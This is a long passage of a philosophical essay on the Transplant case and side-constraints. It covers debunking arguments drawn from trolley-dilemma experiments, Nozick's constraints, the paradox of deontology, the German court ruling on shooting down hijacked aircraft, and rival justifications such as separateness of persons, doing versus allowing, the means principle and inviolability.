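The usual objection, which Bernard Williams pressed, is that it is hard for one person to think at both levels. A surgeon who has read Hare feels that killing the young man is unthinkable, but she also believes that she has this feeling because it is generally useful. If she becomes convinced that today is an exception, why should she still obey the feeling? Hare can say that she should distrust her conviction, and in practice she should. But an archangel who knew that the killing was for the best would approve of it. Hare explains why a good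 surgeon would never operate, and why we should be glad of that, but he does not show that the operation itself must be wrong.

### Explaining the intuition away

Some utilitarians think that our horror at Transplant is poor evidence. Their simplest argument, which needs no experiments, is that a rule against murder does so much good that any sensible society trains its members to feel that it has no exceptions. We would then be horrified by the surgeon whether or not this particular killing was wrong, so our horror can't settle the matter. This argument may undermine the horror as evidence against operating, but it doesn't give us any reason to think that the surgeon should operate.

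Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, and his colleagues argued that people refuse to sacrifice one person because of quick emotional reactions, and approve through slower, deliberate reasoning. In experiments published in 2009, they found that people thought a sacrifice less acceptable when the agent had to use his own physical force on the victim.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated those experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, the same countries that the 2024 review describes. Participants rated how acceptable a sacrifice was from 1 to 9. As planned, the researchers excluded people who already knew such dilemmas, failed attention checks or had technical problems, among others, which removed 80.6 per cent of the sample and left 1,569 people in the main trolley comparison. Having to use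 physical force lowered the average rating by about 0.6 points in Western countries, 0.9 in Eastern ones and 1.1 in Southern ones. The effect remained when the researchers put back the people who knew the dilemmas, so it is probably real and widespread.

According to the debunking argument, our objection to pushing the man depends partly on the use of physical force. But whether a killer uses his muscles or a lever can't matter morally, so we should discount that part of our objection. Peter Unger explains away our reactions to theft in a similar way.

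This removes only part of the objection. A difference of about one point on a nine-point scale leaves a good deal unexplained, and some of the cases that horrify us involve no struggle, such as Bequest, where the killer uses poison. Physical force was also not the only thing that mattered in the experiments. In Western countries it lowered acceptability much more when the death was also the means of saving the others, as it is on the footbridge. Bago and colleagues found less clear evidence of this combined effect in Southern countries and no reliable evidence of it in Eastern ones. But defenders of double effect think we should care whether the agent intends the death, so to that extent people are responding to something that may well be relevant.

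The philosopher Selim Berker has also objected that the psychology contributes very little to the argument. The experiments show that physical force affects our judgments, but they can't show that it is morally irrelevant. We believe it is irrelevant because that seems obvious when we think about it, so we are relying on another moral intuition. The belief that five deaths are worse than one also rests on intuition in the end.

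Greene's picture of cool reasoners and emotional objectors has also become less convincing. Kahane and colleagues describe several studies that link approval of sacrifice to psychopathic and antisocial traits. Some people who would push the man may have reasoned carefully about saving the five, but others may just care less about killing him. These findings don't refute utilitarianism, since people can reach a true conclusion for bad reasons, but they make it harder to dismiss one side's answers by pointing to where they come from.

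The best evidence that something is wrong with these intuitions comes from the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which varied the order of its questions. Among philosophers who would not push the man, 84 per cent would throw the switch if they had seen the switch case first, but only 67 per cent if they had seen the footbridge first. Training evidently doesn't stop irrelevant factors from influencing people's judgments. Yet answers about the footbridge changed much less with the order. If unstable judgments deserve less trust, we should lose the most confidence in the verdict that one may throw the switch, killing one person to save five.

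One reader of Quiggin's post on Crooked Timber noticed that theorists tend to declare intuition unreliable at about the point where it starts to count against their own theory. Anyone who discounts our reaction to Transplant because the case is strange should also discount our reactions to equally strange cases that favour utilitarianism.

If debunking succeeds, utilitarians have nothing left to explain, because the surgeon's act would not be wrong in the stipulated case and we would know why it seemed wrong.

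### Do rival theories do any better?

Utilitarians can also ask which policy all six people in Transplant would choose before learning which of them was healthy. Each would have a five in six chance of living if the surgeon operated and a one in six chance if she didn't, so they would all choose the operation. A utilitarian may say that refusing it favours whoever happens to have working organs. Harris's dying patients, Y and Z, made the same complaint.

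But nobody asked the young man to choose before he knew what his position would be, and when the surgeon did ask him, he refused. We don't usually hold people to bargains they would have made in ignorance. The fact that I would have bought insurance yesterday doesn't entitle the insurer to charge me today. The argument also applies far beyond Transplant. If people did not know whether they would be the billionaire or one of the children, almost all of them would vote to empty the billionaire's account, and the same method would justify taking a spare kidney from anyone who has two. Some utilitarians would welcome both results, but people who reject them have a reason to doubt the method.

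Utilitarians also complain that rival theories make life and death depend on trivial distinctions. Suppose a passer-by is about to turn the trolley away from five workmen when he notices that the side track loops back, so that he would be using the one man's body to stop it. He lets go of the switch and the five die. It is hard to think how he could make this seem reasonable to them. Thomson's own proposal avoids this result, but it relies on a distinction between redirecting an existing threat and introducing a new one, which the five might not find much better.

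Defenders of rights can admit that the loop is a hard case without conceding that the difference between killing and letting die is trivial. People care how a death came about. A family that learns a surgeon killed their son for his organs has a reason for resentment that it would not have if he had died of heart failure, though he would have lost just as much either way. Utilitarians think this equal loss settles the question, while their opponents think it leaves out what the surgeon did to him.

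Rival theories have other difficulties, such as saying how many lives would be enough to justify a killing, or why one may not kill once to prevent several killings. Some of these may prove serious, but they can't show that the surgeon ought to operate. A theory with strange implications about loop cases may still be more believable than one that implies the surgeon should operate in Transplant. Those who give this reply claim only that no one else has explained why the operation is wrong.

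### Accepting the verdict

Finally, a utilitarian can agree that the surgeon should kill the young man in the case as stipulated. Smart responded this way to a similar case, in which a sheriff could prevent deadly riots by framing an innocent man. He admitted that even in his most utilitarian moods he was unhappy with what the theory implied, but he thought that a utilitarian has to accept it.

This is less extreme than it sounds, because judging an act is different from judging the person who does it. A utilitarian can think the killing was for the best and still want the hospital to dismiss the surgeon and a court to imprison her, since someone able to kill a patient in cold blood will probably do it again when it isn't for the best. For a utilitarian who accepts the verdict, these are reasons to discourage such acts, but they don't make the act wrong.

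There is also an argument that we should accept the verdict gladly. It starts from two possible worlds. In one, five patients die for lack of organs and a passer-by outside the hospital lives happily. In the other, a freak wind blows a sharp wire across the passer-by's path at neck height, killing him, and doctors use his organs to save the five. Everything else is the same. If you care about all six people equally, you should presumably hope for the world with the wire.

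Now suppose that God lets you decide which world will be real by pressing one of two buttons, and will then erase your memory of having chosen. It seems you should press the button for the world you hoped for. Then suppose that instead of buttons, God hands you the wire, which you can throw away or fix across the path yourself. The results are the same as before, so the argument concludes that you should fix the wire, which means killing one person to save five.

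The argument is clever because each step is small, and critics disagree about where it goes wrong. One can object at the first step, because hoping that something happens doesn't entitle you to bring it about. In Bequest, someone who cares about everyone equally might hope that the widow dies in her sleep before she can sign the new will, but poisoning her would still be murder.

One can also run the argument backwards. If fixing the wire is murder, and pressing the button is morally the same as fixing the wire, then pressing the button is murder. Pressing it may have seemed innocent only because God, the wind and the loss of memory made the passer-by's death feel like an accident. Which way to run the argument depends on whether we are more confident that you may press the button or that you may not fix the wire.

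Critics who choose the second still have to explain why it matters whether you or the wind put up the wire, since the passer-by dies either way. The natural answer is that you have a duty not to kill him, while the wind has no duties. A utilitarian will reply that this restates the claim that killing him is wrong, without explaining why one man's claim against you should count for more than five people's lives.

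## What a side-constraint is, and why it can look irrational

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) proposed that other people's rights are side-constraints, which limit the acts you may choose from. Of "those acts available to you that don't violate constraints C", you then choose whichever best serves your goal. A utilitarian would ask why one person's claim against you should count for more than five people's lives. Nozick thought it was a mistake to treat the claim as something to weigh.

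### Three ways to take account of a right

Suppose that five gunmen are hunting Dana, who has done nothing wrong. Each of them holds a hostage and will murder the hostage unless Dana dies first. You know where Dana is hiding and could kill her. If you do, there will be one murder instead of five. Let D be the number of people who die and V the number of murders, whoever commits them.

We could take account of Dana's right by treating murder as a bad thing to weigh alongside death. Suppose that each murder is as bad as k extra deaths, on top of the death of the victim. The right act is then the one with the lowest D + kV, where D is the number of deaths and V the number of murders. In Transplant, operating scores 1 + k and sparing the young man scores 5, since deaths from disease are not murders. The surgeon should therefore spare him if k is more than 4. But killing Dana scores 1 + k, while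 refusing always scores five times as much, 5 + 5k. However bad we make murder, the calculation protects Dana no better than it protected Charles.

A theory could instead ignore deaths and choose the act with the lowest V. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it maximizes respect for rights instead of happiness. In his example, which is close to Foot's judge case, someone punishes an innocent person to calm a murderous mob. Hardly anyone holds this view, and the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell writes in *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote* that he knows of nobody who seriously defends it.

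With a side-constraint, you first rule out every act in which you yourself would murder someone, and only then compare scores. Killing Dana is already ruled out, so you never weigh it against refusing.

| Structure | How to choose | Transplant | Dana and the five hostages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | Lowest D + kV | Spare the patient if k is more than 4 | Kill Dana |
| Utilitarianism of rights | Lowest V | Spare the patient | Kill Dana |
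| Side-constraint | Cross out your own murders, then lowest D | Spare the patient | Spare Dana |

Only Dana's case separates the side-constraint from the other two structures, so philosophers who study constraints usually discuss one murder that would prevent several murders, although Transplant is more famous. In *Deontology*, Rawling calls the strategy of adding wrongful killings to the list of bad outcomes "the consequentialist vacuum cleaner", a name he coined with David McNaughton.

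Nozick considered accommodating even Dana's case by giving your own violations an infinitely negative weight, so that no number of other people's violations could outweigh them. He dismissed this kind of device as "gimmicky", but it shows that the side-constraint depends on the word "your". Portmore defends a related idea in *Consequentializing Constraints*. He favours a form of consequentialism that gives up agent-neutrality, so that you should prioritise minimising your own violations over minimising everyone's.

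Nozick mostly avoided the question of whether a side-constraint still holds when breaking it would prevent a catastrophe. A side-constraint could have an exception for catastrophes and still rule out killing Dana to save five.

### The hijacked airliner

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied this kind of reasoning to a law on shooting down aircraft. In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked light aircraft circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank, but he landed after his demands were met. After this incident and the attacks of September 11, 2001, Germany passed a law that let the defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it, even if there were innocent passengers on board.

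Six frequent air travelers challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. The judges reasoned that hijacked passengers are already helpless, and that the state would also treat them as mere objects by shooting them down, "killed as a means to save others". The German constitution protects human dignity above everything else, and the judges held that no law may authorize the state to treat innocent people this way.

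The judges rejected several arguments for the law. They called it an "entirely preposterous fiction" that people who board a plane consent to the state killing them if it is hijacked. They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway. A person's dignity does not depend on how long they have left to live, and people on the ground could rarely be certain what was happening in the air. The most important argument was that the state has a duty to protect the people the hijackers want to kill. The judges accepted this duty but held that the state may fulfil it only by means that the constitution permits. This is Nozick's structure, in which saving lives is the goal and the passengers' rights are the constraint.

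The ruling is in one way stricter than a ban on killing Dana. Dana would live if you refused to kill her, but the ruling forbids killing passengers who would probably die within minutes even if the air force didn't fire.

The claim that the state would use the passengers as a means is less convincing. Shooting down the aircraft would work just as well if they weren't on board. By Thomson's vanishing test, the pilot is more like the person at the trolley switch than like the surgeon. The judges' verdict fits better with a constraint on knowingly killing people who threaten nobody, whether or not the killer uses them. This would also explain why the judges had no objection in principle to shooting down a plane carrying only attackers, who are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back.

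The judges did not decide whether someone who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to sacrifice themselves if an attack threatened to destroy the state. They also struck down the provision on the separate ground that the federal parliament had no power to let the armed forces use military weapons in disaster relief, which is why even the part about planes carrying only attackers fell.

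### The paradox of deontology

Nozick raised the obvious complaint against his own view. If it matters so much that nobody violates a right, shouldn't that be the goal? Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, found a "distinct air of paradox" in theories that include such constraints, and philosophers now call the problem the paradox of deontology. Applied to Dana, it goes like this:

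1. Murder is very bad, which is why there is a constraint against it.
2. If murder is very bad, you should prefer fewer murders to more, other things being equal.
3. If you should prefer one outcome to another, and you can bring it about, it is rational to do so.
4. Killing Dana leads to one murder instead of five, and nothing else of moral importance differs.
5. So it is rational to kill Dana, which is exactly what the constraint forbids.

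Premise 4 is true by stipulation, and deontologists can hardly deny premise 1, so most replies target premise 2 or 3. The problem also arises for injuries and lies, and when there are only two violations to prevent (Hurley 2013, *Paradox of Deontology*).

Some philosophers go further than Scheffler's "air of paradox" and accuse deontology of inconsistency. Hogan (2010) examines this charge in *Deontology, Rationality, and Agent-Centered Restrictions*. But it is consistent to hold both that murders are bad and that you must not commit one to prevent others. A contradiction appears only if we add premise 3 or something like it, which a deontologist may never have accepted. The paradox is better understood as a demand for an explanation. Scheffler describes deontology as caught in a "normative squeeze" between egoists, who ask why you should ever put morality before your own good, and consequentialists,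 who ask why you should put anything before the good of everyone.

### Reasons that refer to the agent

Thomas Nagel rejects premise 3. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he agrees that everybody has a reason to want fewer murders, but he thinks each of us also has agent-relative reasons, which refer to the person who has them. Your reason not to murder Dana is a reason not to commit murder yourself, and the gunmen's murders don't count against it. As Rawling explains, Nagel holds that these reasons restrict what we may do in pursuit of any goal.

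In Nagel's main example, you have had a car accident on a lonely road, and your friends are badly hurt. The only car nearby belongs to an old woman who has panicked and locked herself in her bathroom. You could make her give up the keys by twisting her grandchild's arm. A sore arm is much less bad than your friends' injuries, but most people hesitate. Nagel's explanation is that you would be aiming at the child's pain. If a gentle twist did not work, you would have to twist harder, so you would be guided by something you ought to be trying to avoid.

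Deontologists did not invent agent-relative reasons to escape the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontology gives the example of a parent, who may save their own child even if this means not saving two others. Few people find that paradoxical, although it seems better for two children to survive than one.

The usual objection is that this makes constraints self-indulgent. If you let five hostages die because you don't want to be a murderer, you seem to care more about keeping your hands clean than about their lives. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, answers that deontology is about who is accountable for what. You would be accountable for killing Dana, and the gunmen are accountable for killing the hostages.

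I think a better answer is available, and it need not mention you much at all.

A simpler answer is that you refuse for Dana's sake. She has a claim against you that you not kill her, while the hostages' claims not to be murdered are against the gunmen. The hostages can ask you for help, but Foot argued that duties to help are weaker than duties not to injure. On this answer your refusal no longer looks vain, but we still lack an explanation of why Dana's claim on you should be so much stronger than the hostages' need for help.

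### Is one murder a better outcome than five?

Philippa Foot's reply goes deeper, because she doubted that premise 2 means anything definite. In her 1985 article *Utilitarianism and the Virtues*, she argued that consequentialism is appealing because of the thought that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. But she asked what "better" could mean here. When we say it was a good thing that something happened, we usually mean it was good for somebody, or for a purpose we share. Voorhoeve, introducing an interview with her, explains that she wanted to return the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, for the kinds of things a benevolent person should want.

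A benevolent person wants the hostages to live. In Foot's view, though, benevolence is only one virtue, and justice limits what a benevolent person may aim at. Once justice has ruled out murdering Dana, there is no standpoint outside morality from which her murder leads to the better outcome.

In his reply to Foot, Scheffler argues that the paradox does not need the phrase she disputes. Deontologists themselves think murders are objectionable, so we can ask why they would forbid an objectionable act that reduces the total number of equally objectionable acts, without ranking whole states of affairs. Foot's doubt is also hard to sustain in simple cases. If you read that a gunman murdered one hostage when he might have murdered five, you would be relieved, and you would not need a theory to understand why.

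### Respecting a value without promoting it

Another reply is that the paradox rests on a mistake about the kind of value people have. The assumption is that if something matters, the right response is always to produce as much of it as possible, or as little of it as possible if it is bad. This fits pain and disease, which we simply want less of, but not friendship. If you betrayed a friend so that five strangers would become friends, people would reasonably say you didn't understand friendship.

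Nozick makes a similar point about Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher who held that each of us must never treat people merely as means. Nozick says that if Kant had thought like a utilitarian of rights, he would have told us to minimize such treatment instead. If you kill Dana to reduce the number of murders, you follow that instruction by breaking Kant's actual one.

So a believer in side-constraints can be consistent, but Nozick warns that a consistent position need not be an acceptable one. People who value friendship hope that other people's friendships will last, and would usually do a good deal to help. Likewise, someone who respects Dana should be distressed by the murder of five hostages who matter just as much as she does. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, argues that the paradox is two puzzles, one about rationality and one about value, and that philosophers have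 failed to solve it because they have treated them as one. Denying that we should always promote value answers the puzzle about rationality. We still need to explain why Dana's value makes killing her wrong when the five hostages have the same value. Nozick's answer is that each person is separate and inviolable.

### When you would commit all the murders

Suppose you are the surgeon, and you wounded the five patients yourself, intending to kill them. *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* (Johnson 2019) uses conflicts like this, between an agent's own violations, to argue against the reply from agent-relative reasons. If your reason is to avoid committing murder yourself, then because you would commit fewer murders, it seems to favour killing a sixth person to save the five, which most deontologists still reject.

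One can answer that the reason refers to the present as well as to you, so it is a reason not to murder anyone now. But it is hard to see why a murder should matter more because you would commit it today. The case does help deontologists in one way. If you refuse to kill the sixth person, nobody can accuse you of keeping your hands clean, since refusing makes you the murderer of five people. The explanation for refusing must therefore lie in the sixth person's claim.

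Constraints look much weaker when the victim is also the person who benefits. Suppose a torturer is about to break five of a prisoner's fingers and will stop if you break one. If the prisoner begs you to do it, you surely may, although you would be injuring someone to prevent more injuries of the same kind. If the prisoner refuses, you probably may not. So the constraint seems to let the prisoner decide whether to accept such trades. In Dana's case, the person who bears the loss is not one of those who gain.

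Huemer (2009), in *A Paradox for Weak Deontology*, challenges this view with an example. Captors are giving electric shocks to two prisoners, A and B. A visitor cannot turn the machines off but can turn two dials. One raises A's pain a little and lowers B's by twice as much, and the other does the reverse. Many deontologists would say that turning either dial alone is wrong, because it hurts one person to benefit another. Yet turning both leaves both prisoners better off, so two wrong acts together make a permissible one. Huemer thinks consequentialism offers the most natural way out. A deontologist can reply that we should judge the plan as a whole, and that once the visitor has turned the first dial she owes it to A to turn the second. This seems right if she intends both turns from the start, but it means that whether the first turn is wrong depends on what she does next.

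Kacper Kowalczyk's *People in Suitcases*, which the blog post *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* summarizes, makes a similar argument using ignorance. A train is about to kill two people, and pushing a third off a footbridge would stop it. The three people, A, B and C, are inside suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Each has a two in three chance of living if you push the suitcase and a one in three chance if you don't, so all three have reason to want you to push. Suppose you open the suitcase on the bridge first and find A. Deontologists would say that you may no longer push, although you knew all along that you would find somebody. They can answer that the discovery matters because A now stands only to lose. That is a good reason to respect A's refusal, but it oddly implies that you might do better not to look.

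### What an onlooker should hope for

Premise 2 concerns what you should prefer, and Chappell has built a newer paradox around the preferences of onlookers. In *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, which summarizes his paper *Preference and Prevention*, he distinguishes two kinds of deontologist. "Robust" deontologists think onlookers should also hope that you refuse to kill Dana. "Quiet" deontologists think the constraint concerns only you, and that everyone else should hope you kill her.

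Chappell argues against the robust view by comparing four outcomes. In Five Killings, you do nothing, and the gunmen murder five hostages. In One Killing to Prevent Five, you murder Dana, and the hostages live. In Failed Prevention, you murder Dana, but the gunmen still murder the hostages. In Six Killings, there are six murders, none committed to save lives.

Suppose we score these outcomes by how much an impartial onlooker should want to avoid them, and count an ordinary murder as 1. Five Killings scores 5 and Six Killings scores 6. The robust deontologist says that One Killing to Prevent Five may be worse than Five Killings, so it may score more than 5. Failed Prevention must be worse than One Killing to Prevent Five by more than 1, since Dana dies in both cases and five more people die in Failed Prevention. It therefore scores more than 6. But Failed Prevention is surely no worse than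 Six Killings, because the same number of people die and at least one of the killers was trying to save lives. So Six Killings must also score more than 6, which contradicts its score of 6.

The argument is valid, so a robust deontologist has to deny one of the steps. The best one to deny is the claim that Failed Prevention is no worse than Six Killings. In 2018, Kieran Setiya defended a version of the robust view, on which everyone should prefer that an agent not kill one person to save five. Someone with this view could say that killing a person in order to save others is uniquely bad. But saving five hostages has to be worth at least five points, so murdering Dana to save them would have to be more than five times as bad as murdering her for fun, which is very hard to believe. Cox and Hammerton (2021) argue on other grounds, in *Setiya on Consequentialism and Constraints*, that Setiya's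 account fails to capture important features of constraints.

Most deontologists who have responded to Chappell accept the quiet view instead. He reports that one journal rejected his paper as uninteresting on the grounds that all contemporary deontologists were already quiet. He thinks they underestimate the view's drawbacks. Suppose a robot will push a man off a footbridge to save five people if a majority of onlookers vote for it. Quiet deontologists want the robot to push, so Chappell argues they should abstain and let the utilitarians win. For the same reason, he thinks they should stop campaigning against policies they consider wrong but that would make things go better. It seems to him that a morality is hardly worth having if nobody should want anyone else to follow it.

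A commenter on Chappell's post replied that quiet deontologists may still have good reason to argue against consequentialism in public, because violating rights rarely makes things go better in practice. Chappell broadly agreed, but doubted that this reason applies to many questions of public policy.

Quiet deontologists can also point out that other duties work this way. If a father can save either his daughter or two other children, a stranger who cares about all three equally might hope he saves the two. The stranger can still think the father ought to save his daughter, and would not think less of him for doing so. But the comparison is imperfect, because a father's duty comes from his relationship with his daughter, and you may never have met Dana before today.

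## Rival justifications for side-constraints

Dana is a stranger to you, so whatever makes it wrong to kill her must be something any stranger has, including the five hostages you would save by killing her. Philosophers disagree about what that is. Baumann (2020), in *Trolleys, Transplants and Inequality*, lists about twenty attempts to explain why one may turn a trolley towards one person but not cut up a healthy patient, and reports that none has convinced a significant majority of authors. Five ideas have been especially influential. Most of their defenders were thinking about killing, so Transplant is a fairly easy test of these ideas. Harder tests are Bequest, in which someone poisons a widow so that a charity inherits, and Account, in which someone secretly moves a billionaire's money to a charity.

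### The separateness of persons

A visit to the dentist hurts, but it spares you worse pain later, and the person who suffers in the chair is the one who avoids the toothache. In 1971 the American philosopher John Rawls complained that utilitarians apply this reasoning to a whole society, as if everybody in it were one person. Nozick turned the complaint into an argument for side-constraints, which goes roughly like this:

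1. A greater gain later in your life can justify a loss now, because you receive both.
2. Society is not a person, so when one individual pays for another's benefit, nobody receives both the loss and the gain.
3. Other people's gains therefore don't compensate the individual who pays.
4. It is wrong to impose a loss on somebody who has not agreed to it and gets no compensation.

In Transplant the surgeon takes the young man's only life and gives him nothing in return, so she acts wrongly.

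The dispute is mostly about step 4. In *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, Chappell and Meissner (2023) give a utilitarian answer: the people in need are separate individuals too, with only one life each. If the surgeon spares the young man, five patients die, and his survival does not compensate them. They add that demanding compensation for every sacrifice is egoistic, since other people's interests can give us reason to make one. They also note that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts imposing losses on some to benefit others. Rawls's own theory often requires the rich to bear such losses.

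One can reply that the surgeon imposes nothing on the five by sparing the young man, because their diseases kill them. This is a good reply, but it makes step 4 depend on the difference between killing and letting die, so the separateness of persons can't explain that difference. The consequentialist philosopher Alastair Norcross (2008), in *Two Dogmas of Deontology*, finds a similar weakness in the objection as a whole, which he divides into two claims. The first is that we can't add up harms to different people to find out which outcome is worse, which he thinks is untenable. The second is that such sums don't settle what we ought to do, which he thinks relies on distinctions that almost all consequentialists consider morally irrelevant. It does seem to rely on them, but consequentialists' rejection of a distinction doesn't show that it is unimportant.

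Critics also say that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers of welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough anti-venom for only one of two poison victims and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Utilitarians don't have to make Connie's mistake. An art lover can value each of her paintings separately and still smother a fire with one of them to save five others, regretting the one she loses. Fischer (2024), in *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, thinks that existing versions of the objection are often too weak because they attack parts of consequentialism that its defenders can amend, and this seems to be an example. But the painting analogy leaves out consent, which the young man refused to give.

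The American philosopher Warren Quinn thought that morality should give each person the main say over his own life. *Income Redistribution, Body-Part Redistribution, and Respect for the Separateness of Persons* (Mazor 2019) quotes his remark that if others could kill or injure someone whenever it was best for everyone, morality would picture that person as "a cell in the collective whole". On this view, the young man's complaint is that the surgeon overrules him about his own life, and compensation has little to do with it.

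Chappell draws nearly the opposite lesson in *Separate people have independent value*. He argues that we fully respect people as separate only if we think five people being tortured to death is five times as bad as one. A defender of rights can agree with him about how bad the deaths are and still think the young man has the final say over his organs.

### Doing and allowing harm

*If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) describes a case in which a poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to hospital immediately. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who is trapped. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. Most people think he may drive on. In a variant, the boulder is blocking Bob's road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it will kill Victor. Most people think he may not push it, although in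 both cases Bob would live and Victor would die.

According to the doctrine of doing and allowing harm, it is harder to justify harming someone than to justify letting harm happen to them. This is close to Foot's view that duties not to injure are stricter than duties to help. Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, defended a version of the doctrine that appeals to rights. Woollard explains the argument, which we can break down as follows:

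1. Your body belongs to you and is not a common resource.
2. Something belongs to you only if your needs and wishes count for more than other people's in deciding what happens to it.
3. If others could damage your body whenever this would prevent a greater harm, your needs and wishes would count for no more than theirs.
4. So others may not harm you just because it would prevent a greater harm.

This explains why the young man's refusal matters so much. But Frances Howard-Snyder, whom Woollard quotes, noticed that the argument doesn't single out doing harm. If your body is so important, why isn't there an equally strict duty to keep it alive?

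Woollard answers that having authority over something means being able to keep other people out. It does not give you authority over nature or over what belongs to others. If you get soaked in a sudden rainstorm while I stand beside you with a spare umbrella, I may be mean, but I have not interfered with your body. And if I had to protect your body whatever I had to give up, my own body and belongings would be at your disposal and would not really be mine. So for anything to belong to anyone, people need protection both against being harmed by others and against having to serve others' needs on demand.

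One can still ask why our bodies should belong to us in this sense. We could instead have a weaker claim to them, which protected us equally against harm from other people and harm from disease. But then the young man's claim to his organs would be no stronger than the claim of each of the five patients who needed their bodies repaired. If the larger number of claims prevailed, his organs could be taken to save the five, so they would not really belong to him.

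The switch case is a more serious problem. The passer-by kills one workman when he could have let five die, and most people approve, so the doctrine seems to forbid too much. Thomson eventually decided that most people were wrong. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, discusses Thomson's 2008 article, in which the switch has a third setting that would send the trolley into the passer-by himself. Thomson thinks that he may not kill the workman to save the five when he could sacrifice himself instead. But he doesn't have to sacrifice himself, so he may leave the five to die. In the original case he can't sacrifice himself, but Thomson thinks that if he would not have done so, he may not sacrifice the workman.

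This fits Transplant and the switch into one simple theory, but only by rejecting what most philosophers think about the switch. It is also less convincing if the passer-by would have turned the trolley onto himself.

Kamm argues that the distinction between killing and letting die also permits too much. Foot thought that the driver may steer towards one man because he would otherwise kill five. Suppose the driver can't steer but can press a button that topples a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Or suppose he can stop the trolley with a bomb, but a fragment will kill someone nearby. In both cases he would still kill one person instead of five, but Kamm thinks he may do neither. So how the one person comes to die must matter too.

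Many deontologists say that redirecting an existing threat, as in the switch case, doesn't count as causing a death in the forbidden way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this exemption alongside others, including one for hastening a death that is about to happen anyway. These exemptions match common judgments, but each needs its own justification. Baumann offers a different explanation, based on equality. The six people on the tracks could have swapped places without changing the choice, but a healthy patient can't swap places with a dying one, and only the dying patients stand to gain from the operation. He thinks this makes it unfair to sacrifice the healthy one. Harris's dying patients, Y and Z, would probably find this infuriating, since it protects the person who was already lucky.

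Even if nobody can explain the switch case, other cases give the doctrine a good deal of support. In an example of Foot's, you can rescue five drowning people only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people think you may not do this, although they think you may leave one person to drown to save five others. The person on the road is no use to you in the rescue, so driving over him can't be wrong on the ground that it uses him.

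### Using people and getting them out of the way

The means principle is that it is especially wrong to harm someone by using them, or what is theirs, as a means without their consent. Pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley uses him in this way, while diverting the trolley harms the person on the side track only as a side effect. Victor Tadros defended a version of the principle in *The Ends of Harm* (2011). He argued that each person has the authority to decide which goals to serve. Harming someone as a side effect of pursuing your own goals may wrong them, but using them without their consent also takes that decision away from them, which is a further wrong on top of the harm.

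The older doctrine of double effect, which forbids aiming at harm, has trouble with Transplant because the surgeon can say, as Harris's patients did, that she needs only the organs, not the death. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. A bomber who kills civilians to frighten their government into surrendering could similarly say that he only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. McMahan (1994) points out in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if we accept such excuses.

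Quinn (1989) tried to solve the problem in another paper, *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, which has the same main title as his paper on doing and allowing. He argues that it is enough for the agent to directly intend to affect someone in a way that will harm him, even if she doesn't intend the harm. The surgeon intends to cut the young man open and remove his organs, so it makes no difference whether she also intends his death. Quinn objects to her presumption that the young man is available for her purposes.

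Quinn also distinguished two ways of deliberately affecting someone. An "opportunistic" agent benefits from the victim's presence, while an "eliminative" agent only wants to remove an obstacle or a threat. The surgeon is opportunistic, because without the young man she could save nobody. Explorers who blow up the fat man stuck in the mouth of their cave are eliminative, because they would have been better off if he had never come. Quinn thought that treating someone as a problem, as the explorers do, is objectionable, but that treating someone as a resource, as the surgeon does, is harder to justify.

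Critics object that an agent's intentions can't determine whether an act is permissible. Kamm imagines a driver who turns the trolley away from five people only because the man on the other track is his enemy. His motive is vile, but she thinks turning the trolley is still permissible. Reibetanz (1998) makes a similar objection to Quinn's justification in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, arguing that people can perform clearly permissible acts for the reasons Quinn finds objectionable.

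Defenders of the means principle can reply that it concerns whether the rescue works by way of the victim, not what the agent secretly wants. The enemy's death contributes nothing to saving the five, so the driver does not use him. But this reply makes it harder to deal with Thomson's loop, where most people approve of turning the trolley even though the workman's body stops it. Defenders then have to say either that most people are wrong about the loop or that using someone matters less than the footbridge case suggests.

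The means principle also can't replace the doctrine of doing and allowing. It doesn't explain why Foot's hospital staff may not release the gas that would kill a patient, or why you may not drive over the person trapped on the road, since neither victim would be used as a means. It more plausibly explains why killing someone for his organs is worse than many other killings.

### Inviolability

Kamm and Thomas Nagel defend constraints by asking what it would mean for everyone if you were allowed to kill Dana.

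1. Your moral status depends partly on what others may do to you, whether or not anyone ever does it.
2. If you may kill Dana to save five hostages, others may kill any innocent person in similar circumstances, including each of the hostages.
3. So if the killing is permissible, everyone has a lower status than they would have if it were wrong.
4. If you refuse and the gunmen murder the hostages, nobody's status falls, because the gunmen are not permitted to do it.

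This answers the paradox of deontology more directly than appeals to your own agency do. Respecting Dana also respects the hostages, because it reflects a status that all six share. Kamm mentions a view of this kind in her lectures, on which side-constraints are rights that reflect how we conceive of persons and their status.

Kagan objects that being savable is also a status. If nobody may kill Dana to save you, that limits what others may do for you. In a world that permits such killing, people are less inviolable but more savable. It isn't obvious that they matter less, and the hostages might well prefer to be savable.

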